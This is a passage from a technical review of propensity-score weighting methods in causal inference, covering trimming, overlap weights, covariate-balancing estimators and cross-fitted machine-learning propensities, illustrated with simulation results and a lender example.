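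| Weight for type B | Average estimate | Standard deviation, n = 1,000 | RMSE, n = 1,000 | RMSE, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (correct) | 0.200 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 25 | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.133 | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| 0 (dropped) | 0.100 | 0.015 | 0.101 | 0.100 |

Truncating the weights means deliberately using wrong propensities. A cap of 25 sets r(X) to 0.5 for type B, which produces a Hájek bias, Cov(r, m)/E[r], of −0.033. This cap gives the smallest error with 1,000 applicants, but with 10,000 every cap in the table makes the estimate worse, because the variance shrinks as the sample grows and the bias does not. Bembom and van der Laan (2008) therefore argued for choosing the cap from the data in *Data-adaptive selection of the truncation level for Inverse-Probability-of-Treatment-Weighted estimators*.

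Cole and Hernán (2008), in *Constructing Inverse Probability Weights for Marginal Structural Models*, presented truncation as an informal way to trade bias for precision. They capped the weights at percentiles, such as the 1st and 99th, and then tightened the caps step by step. If both caps reach the median, all the weights are equal and no longer adjust for anything. A percentile cap changes the same share of the weights at any sample size, so its bias need not disappear with more data. In the 1,000 simulated data sets of *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, capping at the 1st and 99th percentiles, or the 5th and 95th, made the estimated survival curves less variable but biased them.

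### The 0.1 rule

Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, looked for the subsample in which an analyst can estimate the treatment effect most precisely. If outcomes vary equally in both treatment groups, the best subsample consists of the units for which

1 / [π(X)(1 − π(X))]

is at most twice its average among the units kept. When propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this gives cutoffs of about 0.1 and 0.9. Crump and colleagues found that dropping everyone outside that range is a good approximation for many other distributions too. The title of their 2006 working paper, *Moving the Goalposts*, acknowledges that the result describes a different population.

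The fixed 0.1 cutoff can fail when one treatment is rare. Zhou, Matsouaka and Thomas (2020), in *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification*, estimated the effect of smoking on birth weight among 157,988 first-time Black mothers in North Carolina. Most had a low propensity to smoke, so the cutoff dropped 82.6% of the mothers. Dropping them raised the standard error from 7.2 to 10.6 grams and changed the estimated effect from −118 to −154 grams. The exact rule would have set a much lower cutoff, because it compares each mother with the average of those kept.

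Results can also depend heavily on the cutoff. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, compared the medical spending of white and Hispanic adults in a 2009 survey. After inverse-propensity weighting for health and demographic differences, the gap was $699. With propensity-score cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.95, it was $1,028 if they truncated and $1,326 if they discarded. With cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.9, it was $1,380 if they truncated and $1,171 if they discarded.

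### When the estimate is not normally distributed

Small propensities can also invalidate the usual confidence interval, which assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed across samples. In *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, Ma and Wang (2019) assume that for x near zero, the share of units with a propensity below x is proportional to x^(γ−1). Propensities near zero are spread evenly when γ = 2, and a smaller γ means more of them are tiny.

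If γ is 2 or more, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is approximately normal in large samples. If γ is between 1 and 2, the estimate has infinite variance and its distribution approaches a Lévy stable distribution, which has heavy tails and is usually lopsided. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1−1/γ) instead of 1/√n. With γ = 1.5, for example, halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four times as much.

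Trimming every unit whose propensity is below a threshold b makes the distribution normal again only if b falls slowly as the sample grows, in which case the trimming bias dominates. The bias is approximately

−m₀ P(π(X) ≤ b),

where m₀ is the mean outcome among units with propensities near zero. Ma and Wang choose b to minimise the mean squared error, which requires

b × P(π(X) ≤ b) = s₀ / (2n m₀²),

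where s₀ is the mean squared outcome among the same units. Suppose the lender's model is wrong for 30% of the applicants it is least likely to approve, and the share of applicants with a propensity below b is √b. The threshold is then 0.014 for 1,000 applicants and 0.003 for 10,000, far below 0.1.

At this threshold the bias is about as large as the random error, so an ordinary confidence interval is centred in the wrong place. Ma and Wang correct the bias by regressing the outcome on the fitted propensity among observed units with small propensities. They use this regression to predict the outcome of every unit below the threshold, observed or not, and add the predictions back into the estimate. The standard bootstrap fails here, so they construct the interval by recomputing the estimate on many random subsamples much smaller than the full sample.

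They applied the method to a job-training program, comparing 185 trainees with 1,157 people from a general survey. Some survey members caused problems because their propensities were near 1, meaning they looked almost certain to be trainees. Without trimming, the estimated gain in annual earnings was $1,451, with an interval from −$1,763 to $2,739. The optimal threshold removed only five people. The corrected estimates stayed close to the experimental benchmark of $1,794 over a range of thresholds.

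The theory assumes a correctly specified propensity model, so the correction addresses the bias from trimming but not the bias from wrong weights. The correction also requires observed outcomes near the threshold. A lender that refuses everyone beyond a cutoff has no such outcomes, so the regression would have to extrapolate.

### Overlap, matching and entropy weights

An analyst can also reduce the influence of units gradually as their propensities approach 0 or 1, without a cutoff. Let h(X) be how much a unit with covariates X should count in the target population. Li and colleagues show that weights of h(X)/π(X) for treated units and h(X)/(1 − π(X)) for untreated units make both groups represent that population. IPW uses h(X) = 1. The table shows some alternatives, scaled so that a unit with a propensity of 0.5 counts as 1.

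| Method | h(X), before scaling | Propensity 0.5 | Propensity 0.2 | Propensity 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPW | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trimming at 0.1 | 1 inside the range, 0 outside | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlap weights | π(1 − π) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Matching weights | the smaller of π and 1 − π | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Entropy weights | −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.29 |

With overlap weights, a treated unit gets a weight of 1 − π̂(X) and an untreated unit gets π̂(X), so no weight exceeds 1. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, these weights give the smallest large-sample variance of any choice of h. They describe patients whom doctors might plausibly treat either way. Matching weights describe roughly the people whom one-to-one matching on the propensity would keep, and entropy weights describe a somewhat broader group. (Entropy balancing is a different method, which solves for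 balanced weights directly.)

If the propensities come from a logistic regression, overlap weights also balance the mean of every covariate in it exactly. The regression chooses its coefficients so that Σ(T − π̂)X = 0, and rearranging this gives

Σ T(1 − π̂)X = Σ (1 − T)π̂X.

The weighted covariate totals of the treated and the untreated are equal even if the logistic model is wrong, but the totals may differ for squares or products that the analyst left out.

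Li and colleagues' comparison of white and Asian adults shows why bounded weights are attractive. With IPW, one woman with a body-mass index of 55.4 carried 33% of the total weight of the 1,446 Asian respondents, whereas the largest overlap weight was 0.09% of the total.

A drawback of changing the target population is that the answer then depends on who currently gets the treatment. Matsouaka and colleagues simulated a treatment whose effect varied with two covariates and averaged 54.75 over everyone. They kept the treatment and the population the same but varied the share of people treated. When 17% received the treatment, the average effect was 69.87 with overlap weights, 75.88 with matching weights and 66.08 with entropy weights. When 83% received it, the averages were 38.79, 35.33 and 42.05, respectively.

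The lender can use overlap weights for a single mean by giving each approved applicant a weight of 1 − π̂(X). With approval rates of 0.8 and 0.02, the overlap population is 89% type A and has an error rate of 0.12. That is correct for this population, but the error rate among all applicants is 0.20.

### Targets that depend on the propensity model

Critics of these weights object that a wrong propensity model does double damage, because it distorts both the weights and the population they are meant to represent. Zhou and colleagues reply that the true propensities define the target, so the target exists even if the analyst's model is wrong. For one mean, the estimate approaches

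E[r(X) ĥ(X) m(X)] / E[r(X) ĥ(X)],

where ĥ(X) is h(X) calculated from the fitted propensities. Since ĥ(X) is close to zero where the fitted propensity is close to 0 or 1, errors there have little influence. Errors at moderate propensities keep theirs.

Zhou and colleagues tested this in two simulated designs with good, moderate and poor overlap. In one design, they left a squared covariate, a product of two covariates or a strong confounder out of the propensity model. In the other, they distorted the covariates much as Kang and Schafer had. The treatment effect was largest at propensities near 0.5, so each method had its own true value. With poor overlap in the first design, the true value was 1.17 for IPW and 1.38 for overlap weights. The table gives results for 1,000 data sets of 2,000 units with poor overlap. Each cell contains the bias as a percentage of the method's true value, the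 RMSE, and the coverage of 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Correct model, first design | Square left out | Strong confounder left out | Covariates badly distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPW | 9%, 0.53, 74% | −32%, 0.71, 92% | 40%, 0.58, 42% | 6%, 0.41, 84% |
| Trimming at 0.1 | 1%, 0.09, 94% | −13%, 0.19, 46% | 29%, 0.41, 0% | 0%, 0.07, 94% |
| Overlap weights | 0%, 0.06, 95% | −11%, 0.17, 33% | 32%, 0.45, 0% | 2%, 0.07, 93% |
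| Matching weights | 0%, 0.07, 96% | −10%, 0.16, 41% | 32%, 0.46, 0% | 1%, 0.07, 95% |
| Entropy weights | 0%, 0.07, 95% | −13%, 0.19, 35% | 32%, 0.44, 0% | 3%, 0.07, 91% |

The objection is wrong if it means that these weights are more sensitive than IPW to a wrong model. With poor overlap, they had a smaller RMSE than IPW in every scenario, and usually a smaller bias. But most of the advantage comes from handling small propensities better. With good overlap and the squared term left out of the propensity model, the bias was about −4% for both IPW and overlap weights.

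In the paper's own results, the three methods do not consistently outperform IPW on coverage when the model omits something important, although according to the abstract they do. When the squared term is omitted, IPW intervals cover the truth 92% of the time because they are very wide, while overlap-weighted intervals are narrow and centred on a wrong value. Switching to overlap weights in this case reduces the standard error, which makes a biased estimate look more reliable.

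Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the bias is close to zero if the treatment affects everyone equally. This doesn't follow, because wrong weights can leave the two groups with different covariates, which biases the comparison even if the effect is the same for everyone. A later simulation with a constant effect shows this bias.

### Doubly robust estimates as overlap worsens

In that simulation, from *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, Yang, Thomas and Li (2026) drew 10,000 data sets of 500 units for each setting. The true effect was 1 for every unit. With about 40% of units treated, no propensities fell outside 0.05 to 0.95 under good overlap, but 36% did under poor overlap. To make a model wrong, they replaced one covariate with its square. The table gives the RMSE.

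| Estimator | Both models right | Propensity wrong | Outcome wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPW, good overlap | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| AIPW, poor overlap | 0.47 | 0.24 | 2.11 | 1.07 |
| AIPW trimmed at 0.05, poor overlap | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| IPW, poor overlap | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Regression, poor overlap | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Overlap weights, poor overlap | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.76 |

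When overlap is poor and the outcome model is wrong but the propensity model is correct, AIPW has a bias of only −0.07, as double robustness implies, but its RMSE is about twice that of IPW or the wrong outcome regression. The correct propensity model produces large weights, which multiply the outcome model's errors. If the propensity model is also wrong, the RMSE halves because the wrong weights happen to be less extreme, but the bias becomes −0.98.

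Overlap weights do very well with a correct propensity model, but their bias is −0.74 with a wrong one. Trimmed AIPW is accurate as long as either the propensity model or the outcome model is right. When treatment was rarer, at 10%, untrimmed AIPW with a wrong outcome model had an RMSE of 4.06 under poor overlap, and trimming reduced it to 0.26.

Yang and colleagues advise analysts to check overlap first and, if it is poor, to consider a population with better overlap. Their simulation cannot show how much the effect might change with the population, because it assumes a constant effect. Trimming only the AIPW correction can also remove the protection that a correct propensity model gives. Suppose the lender drops type B from the correction but still averages its old predictions of 0.10 and 0.20 over all applicants. The estimate remains 0.15 even with correct propensities, because nothing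 corrects the prediction for type B.

Yang and colleagues also compared two operations for uterine fibroids in 1,060 patients. The estimated difference in quality of life was 4.93 points with AIPW (confidence interval 1.41 to 8.45) and 3.55 with overlap weights (0.27 to 6.83). They suggest the effect may vary between patients, but the intervals are wide enough that chance could also explain the gap.

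### When the new population answers the question

Li and colleagues give good reasons not to make the whole study population the default target. The average effect over everyone is the effect of switching every patient from one treatment to the other, which no doctor would do if one of them is known to harm certain patients. Many data sets are also not samples of any natural population, and randomised trials often enrol whoever is convenient. If a hospital wants guidance on patients whose treatment its doctors disagree about, the overlap population is close to the one it needs to study. Matsouaka and colleagues also prefer the overlap population when the lack of overlap is structural, for example when some patients can never receive one of the treatments.

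When a question specifies a population, an estimate for a different population does not answer it. If a regulator asks how often the lender's model is wrong for all applicants, the figure of 0.12 for the overlap population is not an answer, because it gives little weight to type B, for whom the model is wrong most often. Similarly, an estimate of a drug's effect in typical users is weak evidence about its effect in the kinds of patients who rarely receive it, even if the estimate has a smaller standard error.

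An analyst who changes the population can choose the new one before looking at the outcomes and describe it by its covariates, since few readers can picture "people with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9". If the original question still matters, the analyst may be able to give limits instead of an estimate. Li and colleagues cite the economist Charles Manski's 1990 result that such limits exist whenever the outcome is bounded. If the lender drops type B, it has an error rate of 0.10 for half its applicants and no estimate for the rest, so the rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55.

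## Fitting the propensity model to balance the covariates, 2012–2024

Truncation and overlap weights limit the harm from poorly estimated propensities without changing how the propensity model is fitted. From 2012 onwards, several researchers changed the fitting method. In ordinary logistic regression, the coefficients are estimated by maximum likelihood, so the fitted propensities predict selection as well as the model allows. But the analyst needs the propensities only for the weights, and a model that predicts selection well can still give a few units extreme weights. With the newer methods, the analyst fits the coefficients so that covariate averages in the weighted sample match a target, usually the averages in the whole population.

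Analysts already sought this covariate balance by trial and error. They fitted a model, compared the weighted averages, and added terms until the averages agreed, though nothing guaranteed that they would. In *Covariate balancing propensity score*, Imai and Ratkovic (2014) note that this cycle had been called the "propensity score tautology", because analysts judge a propensity score to be right if it balances the covariates.

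### The balance equation

Weights can have the right total but represent the wrong number of each type, as the lender's did with fitted propensities of 0.6 and 0.3. The balance equation rules out such errors:

(1/n) Σ (T/π̂(X) − 1) X = 0.

Here X includes a constant, so there is one equation for the total weight and one for each covariate. For the lender, all the weights must add up to 1,000 and those of type B to 500. The weights must therefore be the correct ones, 1.25 and 5, which give an estimate of 0.20.

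Maximum likelihood would give the same weights in this case, because a logistic regression can fit any two approval rates. The two methods differ when the model is too simple. Suppose the lender sorts applicants into grades 0, 1 and 2, and approves 80% of the first two grades and 20% of the last. A logistic curve with one slope cannot reproduce this drop. The table shows how many applicants the approved applicants represent after weighting.

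| Grade | Applicants | Approved | Weighted, maximum likelihood | Weighted, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 320 | 375 | 364 |
| 1 | 200 | 160 | 274 | 272 |
| 2 | 400 | 80 | 315 | 364 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 964 | 1,000 |

The balanced weights still give the wrong number of applicants in each grade, but the weighted average grade is now exactly 1, the same as among all applicants. If the audited model is wrong for 10%, 20% and 30% of applicants in the three grades, respectively, the true error rate is 0.20. The balanced estimate is also 0.20, while the Hájek estimate with maximum-likelihood weights is 0.194.

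The balanced estimate is right because the error rate rises linearly with the grade. The bias of the weighted estimate is E[(r(X) − 1)m(X)], and in large samples the balance equation makes E[(r(X) − 1)X] zero. If m(X) is a linear function of X, the bias is also zero, even though r(X) is not 1. If m(X) is not linear, only the part that a linear function misses can cause bias.

Logistic regression also satisfies a balance equation of a kind. The maximum-likelihood condition that makes overlap weights balance the covariates, Σ (T − π̂)X = 0, is the same as

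Σ (T/π̂ − 1) π̂X = 0.

Each unit's contribution to the fitting is multiplied by its fitted propensity, so the units with the smallest propensities count least, even though they receive the largest inverse-propensity weights.

### Entropy balancing

Hainmueller (2012), in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, obtained balance without writing down a propensity model at all. The method reweights the untreated group until chosen covariate averages equal those of the treated group. The analyst can include squares, to match variances as well as means. Many sets of weights usually satisfy these conditions, and entropy balancing picks the positive weights, adding up to 1, that minimise

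Σ w ln w.

This sum is smallest when all the weights are equal, so the method departs from equal weights only as far as balance requires.

The lender can use entropy balancing to weight its approved applicants so that they resemble the refused ones, of whom 100 are type A and 400 are type B. Each approved applicant of type A gets a weight of 0.0005 and each of type B gets 0.008, which gives type B 80% of the total weight. The weighted error rate is 0.26, which is the estimate for the 500 refused applicants. Averaging it with the observed rate of 0.14 for the 500 approved applicants gives an overall error rate of 0.20.

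Hainmueller did not say when entropy balancing would be consistent. Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, showed that it is consistent if either the outcome or the log-odds of selection is linear in the balanced covariates. The weights are always proportional to exp(θ·X) for some coefficients θ, as the odds are in a logistic regression. Entropy balancing therefore fits a logistic propensity model, though not by maximum likelihood.

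To prove the other half of the result, Zhao and Percival added a linear outcome model to the estimate, as AIPW does. The correction is exactly zero because the weighted group and its target have the same covariate averages, and therefore the same average prediction. The original estimate thus already has the protection a linear outcome model would provide. It stays within the range of the observed outcomes, and it reaches the smallest possible large-sample variance if the log-odds and both potential-outcome means are linear. The theorem concerns the effect of a treatment on those who received it. Estimating this effect requires only one group's missing mean, as with the lender's rate for refused applicants.

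### The covariate balancing propensity score

Imai and Ratkovic kept an explicit propensity model, usually logistic, and chose its coefficients to make the two weighted groups alike:

(1/n) Σ [T/π̂(X) − (1 − T)/(1 − π̂(X))] X = 0.

They call the result the covariate balancing propensity score (CBPS). The "just-identified" version uses only these balance conditions, one per coefficient. The "overidentified" version adds the maximum-likelihood conditions. Usually no set of coefficients can satisfy both, so this version minimises a weighted measure of how far all the conditions are from holding. If that measure is larger than chance would explain, the propensity model is probably wrong.

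They tested CBPS on 10,000 samples from the Kang–Schafer design. The table gives the RMSE for samples of 1,000 units. Both models are wrong in every column except the last, where only the outcome model is wrong.

| Estimator | Logistic regression | CBPS, balance only | CBPS, balance and likelihood | True propensities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz–Thompson | 2,371 | 3.02 | 6.75 | 10.53 |
| Hájek | 12.71 | 2.06 | 2.39 | 2.25 |
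| Weighted regression | 3.30 | 3.40 | 3.36 | 1.47 |
| AIPW | 1,371 | 4.02 | 4.25 | 1.81 |

CBPS removes the extreme errors, and with it the simple Hájek estimator does slightly better than with the true propensities. It does not improve weighted regression, which extreme weights had not harmed much. Kang and Schafer's plain regression has an RMSE of about 1.7, still lower than that of every CBPS estimate in the table. The better balance came with a worse fit to the selection, and the test built into the overidentified version mostly failed to detect that the model was wrong.

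Imai and Ratkovic also tried boosting, which Ridgeway and McCaffrey had recommended for the same simulation. Boosted propensities did much worse than CBPS in the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators, but better in weighted regression and AIPW. In a job-training data set where the correct estimate was zero, one-to-one matching on logistic propensities gave −$1,209, and matching on the two versions of CBPS gave −$655 and −$505. The standard errors were all above $1,200, so chance could account for the improvement.

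In another simulation, with a correct propensity model, Zhao and Percival found that the overidentified version had a smaller variance than ordinary IPW but a noticeable bias. They suspected that the fitting algorithm had stopped at a local solution, or that mixing the two sets of conditions made the estimates converge slowly. Entropy balancing had no such bias. It was more precise when they balanced covariates that affected only the outcome, so they recommended including these.

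CBPS makes the treated and untreated groups resemble each other, but both can differ from the population in the same way. The estimate of a single mean can therefore be biased even when the outcome is linear.

### Why calibration reduces relative errors

Tan (2017), in *Regularized calibrated estimation of propensity scores with model misspecification and high-dimensional data*, returned to the balance equation for one mean, which several researchers had derived independently and which goes back to a 1991 survey paper by Folsom. For a logistic model with log-odds γ·X, the coefficients that solve it also minimise the loss

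(1/n) Σ [T exp(−γ·X) + (1 − T) γ·X].

Tan calls this calibrated estimation. The fitted weights are 1 + exp(−γ·X), where the 1 counts the observed unit and the exponential term stands for unobserved units. The lender obtained the same weights by applying entropy balancing to its refused applicants and then adding the approved ones. For a treatment effect, Tan fits the propensity model twice, once for each potential outcome. A large difference between the two fits is a sign that the model is wrong.

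Earlier work had established double robustness, which is of little help if both models are wrong. Tan asked whether calibration gives better propensities than maximum likelihood without any assumption about the outcome. In large samples, maximum likelihood minimises the average of

L = π ln(π/π̂) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − π̂)),

while calibrated estimation minimises the average of K + L, where

K = r − 1 − ln r

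and r is again π/π̂. The added term grows quickly when the fitted propensity is too low.

In Tan's example, the model estimates a true propensity of 0.05 as 0.005, which makes the weight ten times too large. L is about 0.07 both for this error and for estimating a propensity of 0.5 as 0.32, which makes the weight only 1.6 times too large. Maximum likelihood therefore penalizes the two errors about equally. Calibrated estimation penalizes the first much more heavily, because K is 6.7 for the first and 0.12 for the second.

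The relative error matters because it limits the bias:

|bias| ≤ √E[(r − 1)²] × √E[Y²].

If r never exceeds a limit R ≥ 2, then (r − 1)² is at most 5R/3 times K, so a small average K guarantees a small average squared relative error. No multiple of L gives such a guarantee. This argument favours calibration in general, but it does not prove that calibration has less bias for every outcome, and the bound is loose when R is large.

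Tan extended the Kang–Schafer simulation to as many as 200 covariates and several outcome formulas. When the propensity model was wrong, maximum likelihood did especially badly if the outcome rose steeply where propensities were small. When both methods penalized large coefficients, calibration had a mean squared error similar to or smaller than that of maximum likelihood in every setting. Its propensity estimates had slightly larger absolute errors, but their ratios to the true propensities were closer to 1.

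*Covariate Balancing Propensity Score by Tailored Loss Functions* (2016) generalises the approach with a loss function chosen to suit the quantity being estimated, such as the average effect on the treated. Minimising that loss balances every covariate in the selected model exactly.

### When exact balance is impossible

The balance equation may have no solution. Suppose every approved applicant earns more than $30,000 and the refused ones earn $25,000 on average. No positive weights on the approved applicants can give them a weighted average income of $25,000. A logistic regression would still have a solution if some refused applicants earned more than some approved ones, since it has no solution only when a linear function of the covariates separates the two groups.

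Zhao and Percival prove that under overlap, the chance that entropy balancing has a solution approaches 1 as the sample grows, but with many covariates the sample may have to be large. In Tan's simulations with 20 covariates and 200 units, or 50 covariates and up to 400 units, the algorithm for exact calibration failed to converge in 30% to 99% of samples.

Tan's remedy is to accept approximate balance. The lasso, a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, replaces each exact equation with a tolerance:

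|(1/n) Σ (T/π̂(X) − 1) Xⱼ| ≤ λ.

The penalty does not apply to the constant, so the weights still add up to n. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (2021) describes entropy balancing with similar tolerances. If the outcome is linear in the covariates with coefficients βⱼ, the remaining bias is at most λ Σ|βⱼ|. For the original lender, whose error rate is 0.2 higher for type B than for type A, a tolerance of 0.1 on the share of type B would allow a bias of up to 0.02.

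Tan applied the method to 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart. The analysis had 1,855 covariates and interactions to balance. Before weighting, the largest gap between the treated patients and the whole sample was 35% of a standard deviation. Penalised calibration and penalised maximum likelihood both reduced it to about 10%, but calibration needed 32 nonzero coefficients, compared with 188 for maximum likelihood, and its weights varied less.

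Even when an exact solution exists, it can require extreme weights. Wang and Zhou (2016), in *Robust Estimation of Propensity Score Weights via Subclassification*, studied 2,330 American children to learn whether school meals contribute to obesity. One calibration method they tried, which can produce negative weights, matched the covariate averages exactly, but its five most extreme weights were 1,350, 1,259, −959, −943 and 677. A few children could therefore have determined the result.

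### Weights from subclasses

Wang and Zhou instead use the propensity model only to rank the units. They divide the ranking into classes of roughly equal size and replace each unit's fitted propensity with the share of its class that received the treatment. If 40 of the 200 units in a class were treated, each treated unit gets a weight of 5. The treated units' weights in each class add up to the size of the class, so the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimates are identical.

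For the lender with three grades, the logistic curve has the wrong shape but ranks the grades correctly. Five classes of 200 applicants would therefore each contain a single grade, and the weighted numbers would be 400, 200 and 400, as they should be. The method cannot fix a wrong ranking. It is related to recalibration, which analysts later used to correct machine-learned propensities.

The usual choice of five classes generally leaves some bias no matter how large the sample is, because propensities still vary within a class. Wang and Zhou prove that the bias disappears fast enough if the number of classes grows faster than √n. They use the largest number of classes for which every class contains at least one treated and one untreated unit.

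They tested the method on a version of the Kang–Schafer design in which the treatment had no effect, but the treated and untreated groups differed by about 20 points before weighting. With 1,000 units and a wrong propensity model, the RMSE of the Hájek estimator was 9.96 with logistic weights, 6.24 with overidentified CBPS, 5.93 with calibration and 5.61 with subclasses. Trimming the logistic weights at their 95th percentile gave 6.15, so most of the improvement came from controlling extreme weights. Nearly all the remaining error was bias. When the analyst had the right covariates, calibration had an RMSE of 0.07, compared with 1.25 for subclasses, because the outcome was linear in the covariates that calibration balanced.

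### Balancing the wrong functions

That last result depends on balancing the right functions of the covariates. Imai and Ratkovic acknowledge that theory gives little guidance on which functions to choose, and Wang and Zhou warn that matching a few averages can create an illusion of balance. Suppose the lender's model is wrong for 10% of grade 0, 40% of grade 1 and 10% of grade 2, perhaps because the middle grade is the hardest to predict. The true error rate is 0.16, but the weights that balance the average grade give 0.182. Also balancing the squared grade would solve the problem here. But with many covariates, there are too many squares and products to balance them all, and the analyst can't tell from the covariates which of these terms matter for the outcome.

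Katsumata (2024), in *How should we estimate inverse probability weights with possibly misspecified propensity score*, proposed bringing the whole joint distribution of the covariates as close to the population's as the propensity model allows. The method, distribution balancing weighting, minimises

Σ [T/π̂(X) + ln π̂(X)].

Apart from a constant, this estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted weights, and so requires no knowledge of the true ones. Adding the maximum-likelihood loss to it gives Tan's calibration loss. Katsumata therefore regards calibration as a compromise between the two and argues that the new loss controls the error of the weights better on its own. For a logistic model, it leads to the equation

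Σ (T/π̂ − 1)(1 − π̂)X = 0,

which gives the most influence to units with small propensities, where maximum likelihood gives the least.

The basic version does not make the weights add up to n, so Katsumata adds that condition, along with a small penalty on the coefficients. Without the penalty, the normalised method gives the lender weighted totals of about 340, 242 and 419 for the three grades. These are closer overall to 400, 200 and 400 than the balanced totals were, but the average grade is now too high. The estimate improves from 0.182 to 0.172 when the middle grade has the most errors, and worsens from 0.200 to 0.208 when errors rise steadily with the grade. Katsumata recommends adding an outcome model through AIPW. With a linear outcome model fitted using the same weights, the estimates become 0.173 and 0.200 respectively.

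In Katsumata's own example, selection depends on a covariate and its square, but the fitted model leaves out the square. Maximum likelihood estimated the propensities more accurately than the new method, with an RMSE of 0.131 compared with 0.198, but the average squared relative error of its weights was 4.14, compared with 0.38 for the new method.

Katsumata then ran 2,000 simulations per setting with the Kang–Schafer covariates, six outcome formulas, and both the original and the reversed selection. The table shows the RMSE of AIPW for three of the formulas, with 1,000 units and both models wrong.

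| Outcome, selection | Maximum likelihood | CBPS | Calibration | Entropy balancing | Katsumata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, original | 129 | 3.97 | 3.14 | 2.46 | 2.99 |
| Linear, reversed | 3.39 | 3.63 | 2.58 | 4.00 | 2.18 |
| Quadratic, original | 187 | 7.83 | 6.30 | 4.41 | 6.03 |
| Quadratic, reversed | 7.37 | 7.61 | 6.05 | 8.88 | 5.38 |
| Exponential, original | 355 | 14.81 | 11.93 | 8.68 | 11.41 |
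| Exponential, reversed | 13.54 | 14.02 | 11.04 | 16.07 | 9.80 |

Katsumata's method beat calibration in all twelve combinations of outcome and selection, but only by 1% to 16%. Entropy balancing did better than Katsumata's method in five of the twelve and much worse in four. Katsumata applied entropy balancing directly to the whole population, which implies propensities that can exceed 1. It therefore loses the double robustness that Zhao and Percival had proved for the effect on the treated. For the linear outcome, plain regression still beat every method in the table under the original selection, but did worse than all of them under the reversed selection.

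Katsumata also applied the method to a study of occupied France by Ferwerda and Miller, who asked whether leaving local government to the Vichy regime reduced sabotage. Towns near the line between the German and Vichy zones were assigned to one side or the other nearly at random, but resistance fighters could cross the line to attack, which would distort the comparison. Towns further away were less exposed to this problem but differed more in population, terrain and politics. A lasso regression picked 16 of 54 candidate terms (covariates, squares and products) as relevant to the outcome, and 13 of those were squares or products that balancing simple averages would miss.

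The methods' estimates diverged beyond 25 km from the line, and the calibration weights could not be computed beyond 30 km. Katsumata's estimates fell steeply towards zero with distance, which suggests that Vichy rule reduced sabotage only near the line and that fighters crossing from the Vichy zone may explain part of the effect. Katsumata's method had the lowest estimated upper limit on the bias from remaining differences in the recorded covariates, but the study cannot show which method was most accurate because the true effect is unknown.

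## Machine-learned propensities, recalibration and adaptive normalisation, 2016–2026

An analyst who balances covariates has to choose which squares and products to balance. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks seem to make that choice unnecessary, because they fit such terms automatically and, with enough data, can approximate almost any propensity. A learner whose fitted values converge to the true propensity is not misspecified, but it may converge so slowly that its errors still dominate the estimate, and its fitted probabilities may be too close to 0 or 1 to invert reliably. Most of the methods below address one of these two problems.

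### Why slow learning spoils a weighted estimate

The error of a correctly specified logistic regression shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. Renson, Montoya and colleagues (2025) note in *Pulling back the curtain*, a guide for epidemiologists, that the errors of random forests and boosted trees may shrink only in proportion to n^(−1/4), in which case halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The error of an IPW estimate based on such a learner usually shrinks at the same slow rate. Its confidence interval still narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so with more data the interval becomes too narrow to account for the bias.

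AIPW is less affected because its bias, E[(m̂(X) − m(X))(1 − r(X))], contains both models' errors. It can be no larger than

√E[(m̂(X) − m(X))²] × √E[(1 − r(X))²].

If both models improve with more data, this product shrinks faster than either error alone. The table shows an example in which each error equals n^(−0.3).

| Units | Each model's error | 1/√n | Product of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
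| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 0.0040 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |

If the random error is about 1/√n, the bias of IPW could be six times the random error with 10,000 units and 16 times with a million. Over the same range, the largest possible bias of AIPW falls from 0.4 to 0.25 times the random error.

The usual AIPW interval is therefore valid if the product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. It is enough for both errors to shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4), and a model whose error shrinks faster can offset one whose error shrinks more slowly. Renson and colleagues call this "rate double robustness" and distinguish it from ordinary double robustness, which requires only one correct model but guarantees only that the estimate converges.

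### Cross-fitting step by step

A flexible model also tends to overfit its training data. Suppose the lender's outcome model exactly reproduced the result for every approved applicant. Its prediction errors would all be zero, so the AIPW correction would also be zero, and even correct propensities could not fix the predictions for refused applicants. A propensity model that exactly reproduced the approval decisions would give every approved applicant a propensity of 1. All the weights would then be equal, and the Hájek estimate would again be 0.14.

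Double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues circulated in 2016 and published in 2018, avoids this by never using a model on the units that trained it. Klaassen, Rabenseifner and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation*, set out the procedure, called cross-fitting. With 1,000 applicants and five folds, the lender would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the applicants at random into five folds of 200.
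2. Set one fold aside and fit the propensity and outcome models to the other 800 applicants.
3. Use these models to calculate m̂(X) + [T/π̂(X)](Y − m̂(X)) for each of the 200 applicants set aside.
4. Repeat for the other four folds.
5. Average the 1,000 values. Their standard deviation divided by √n is the usual standard error.

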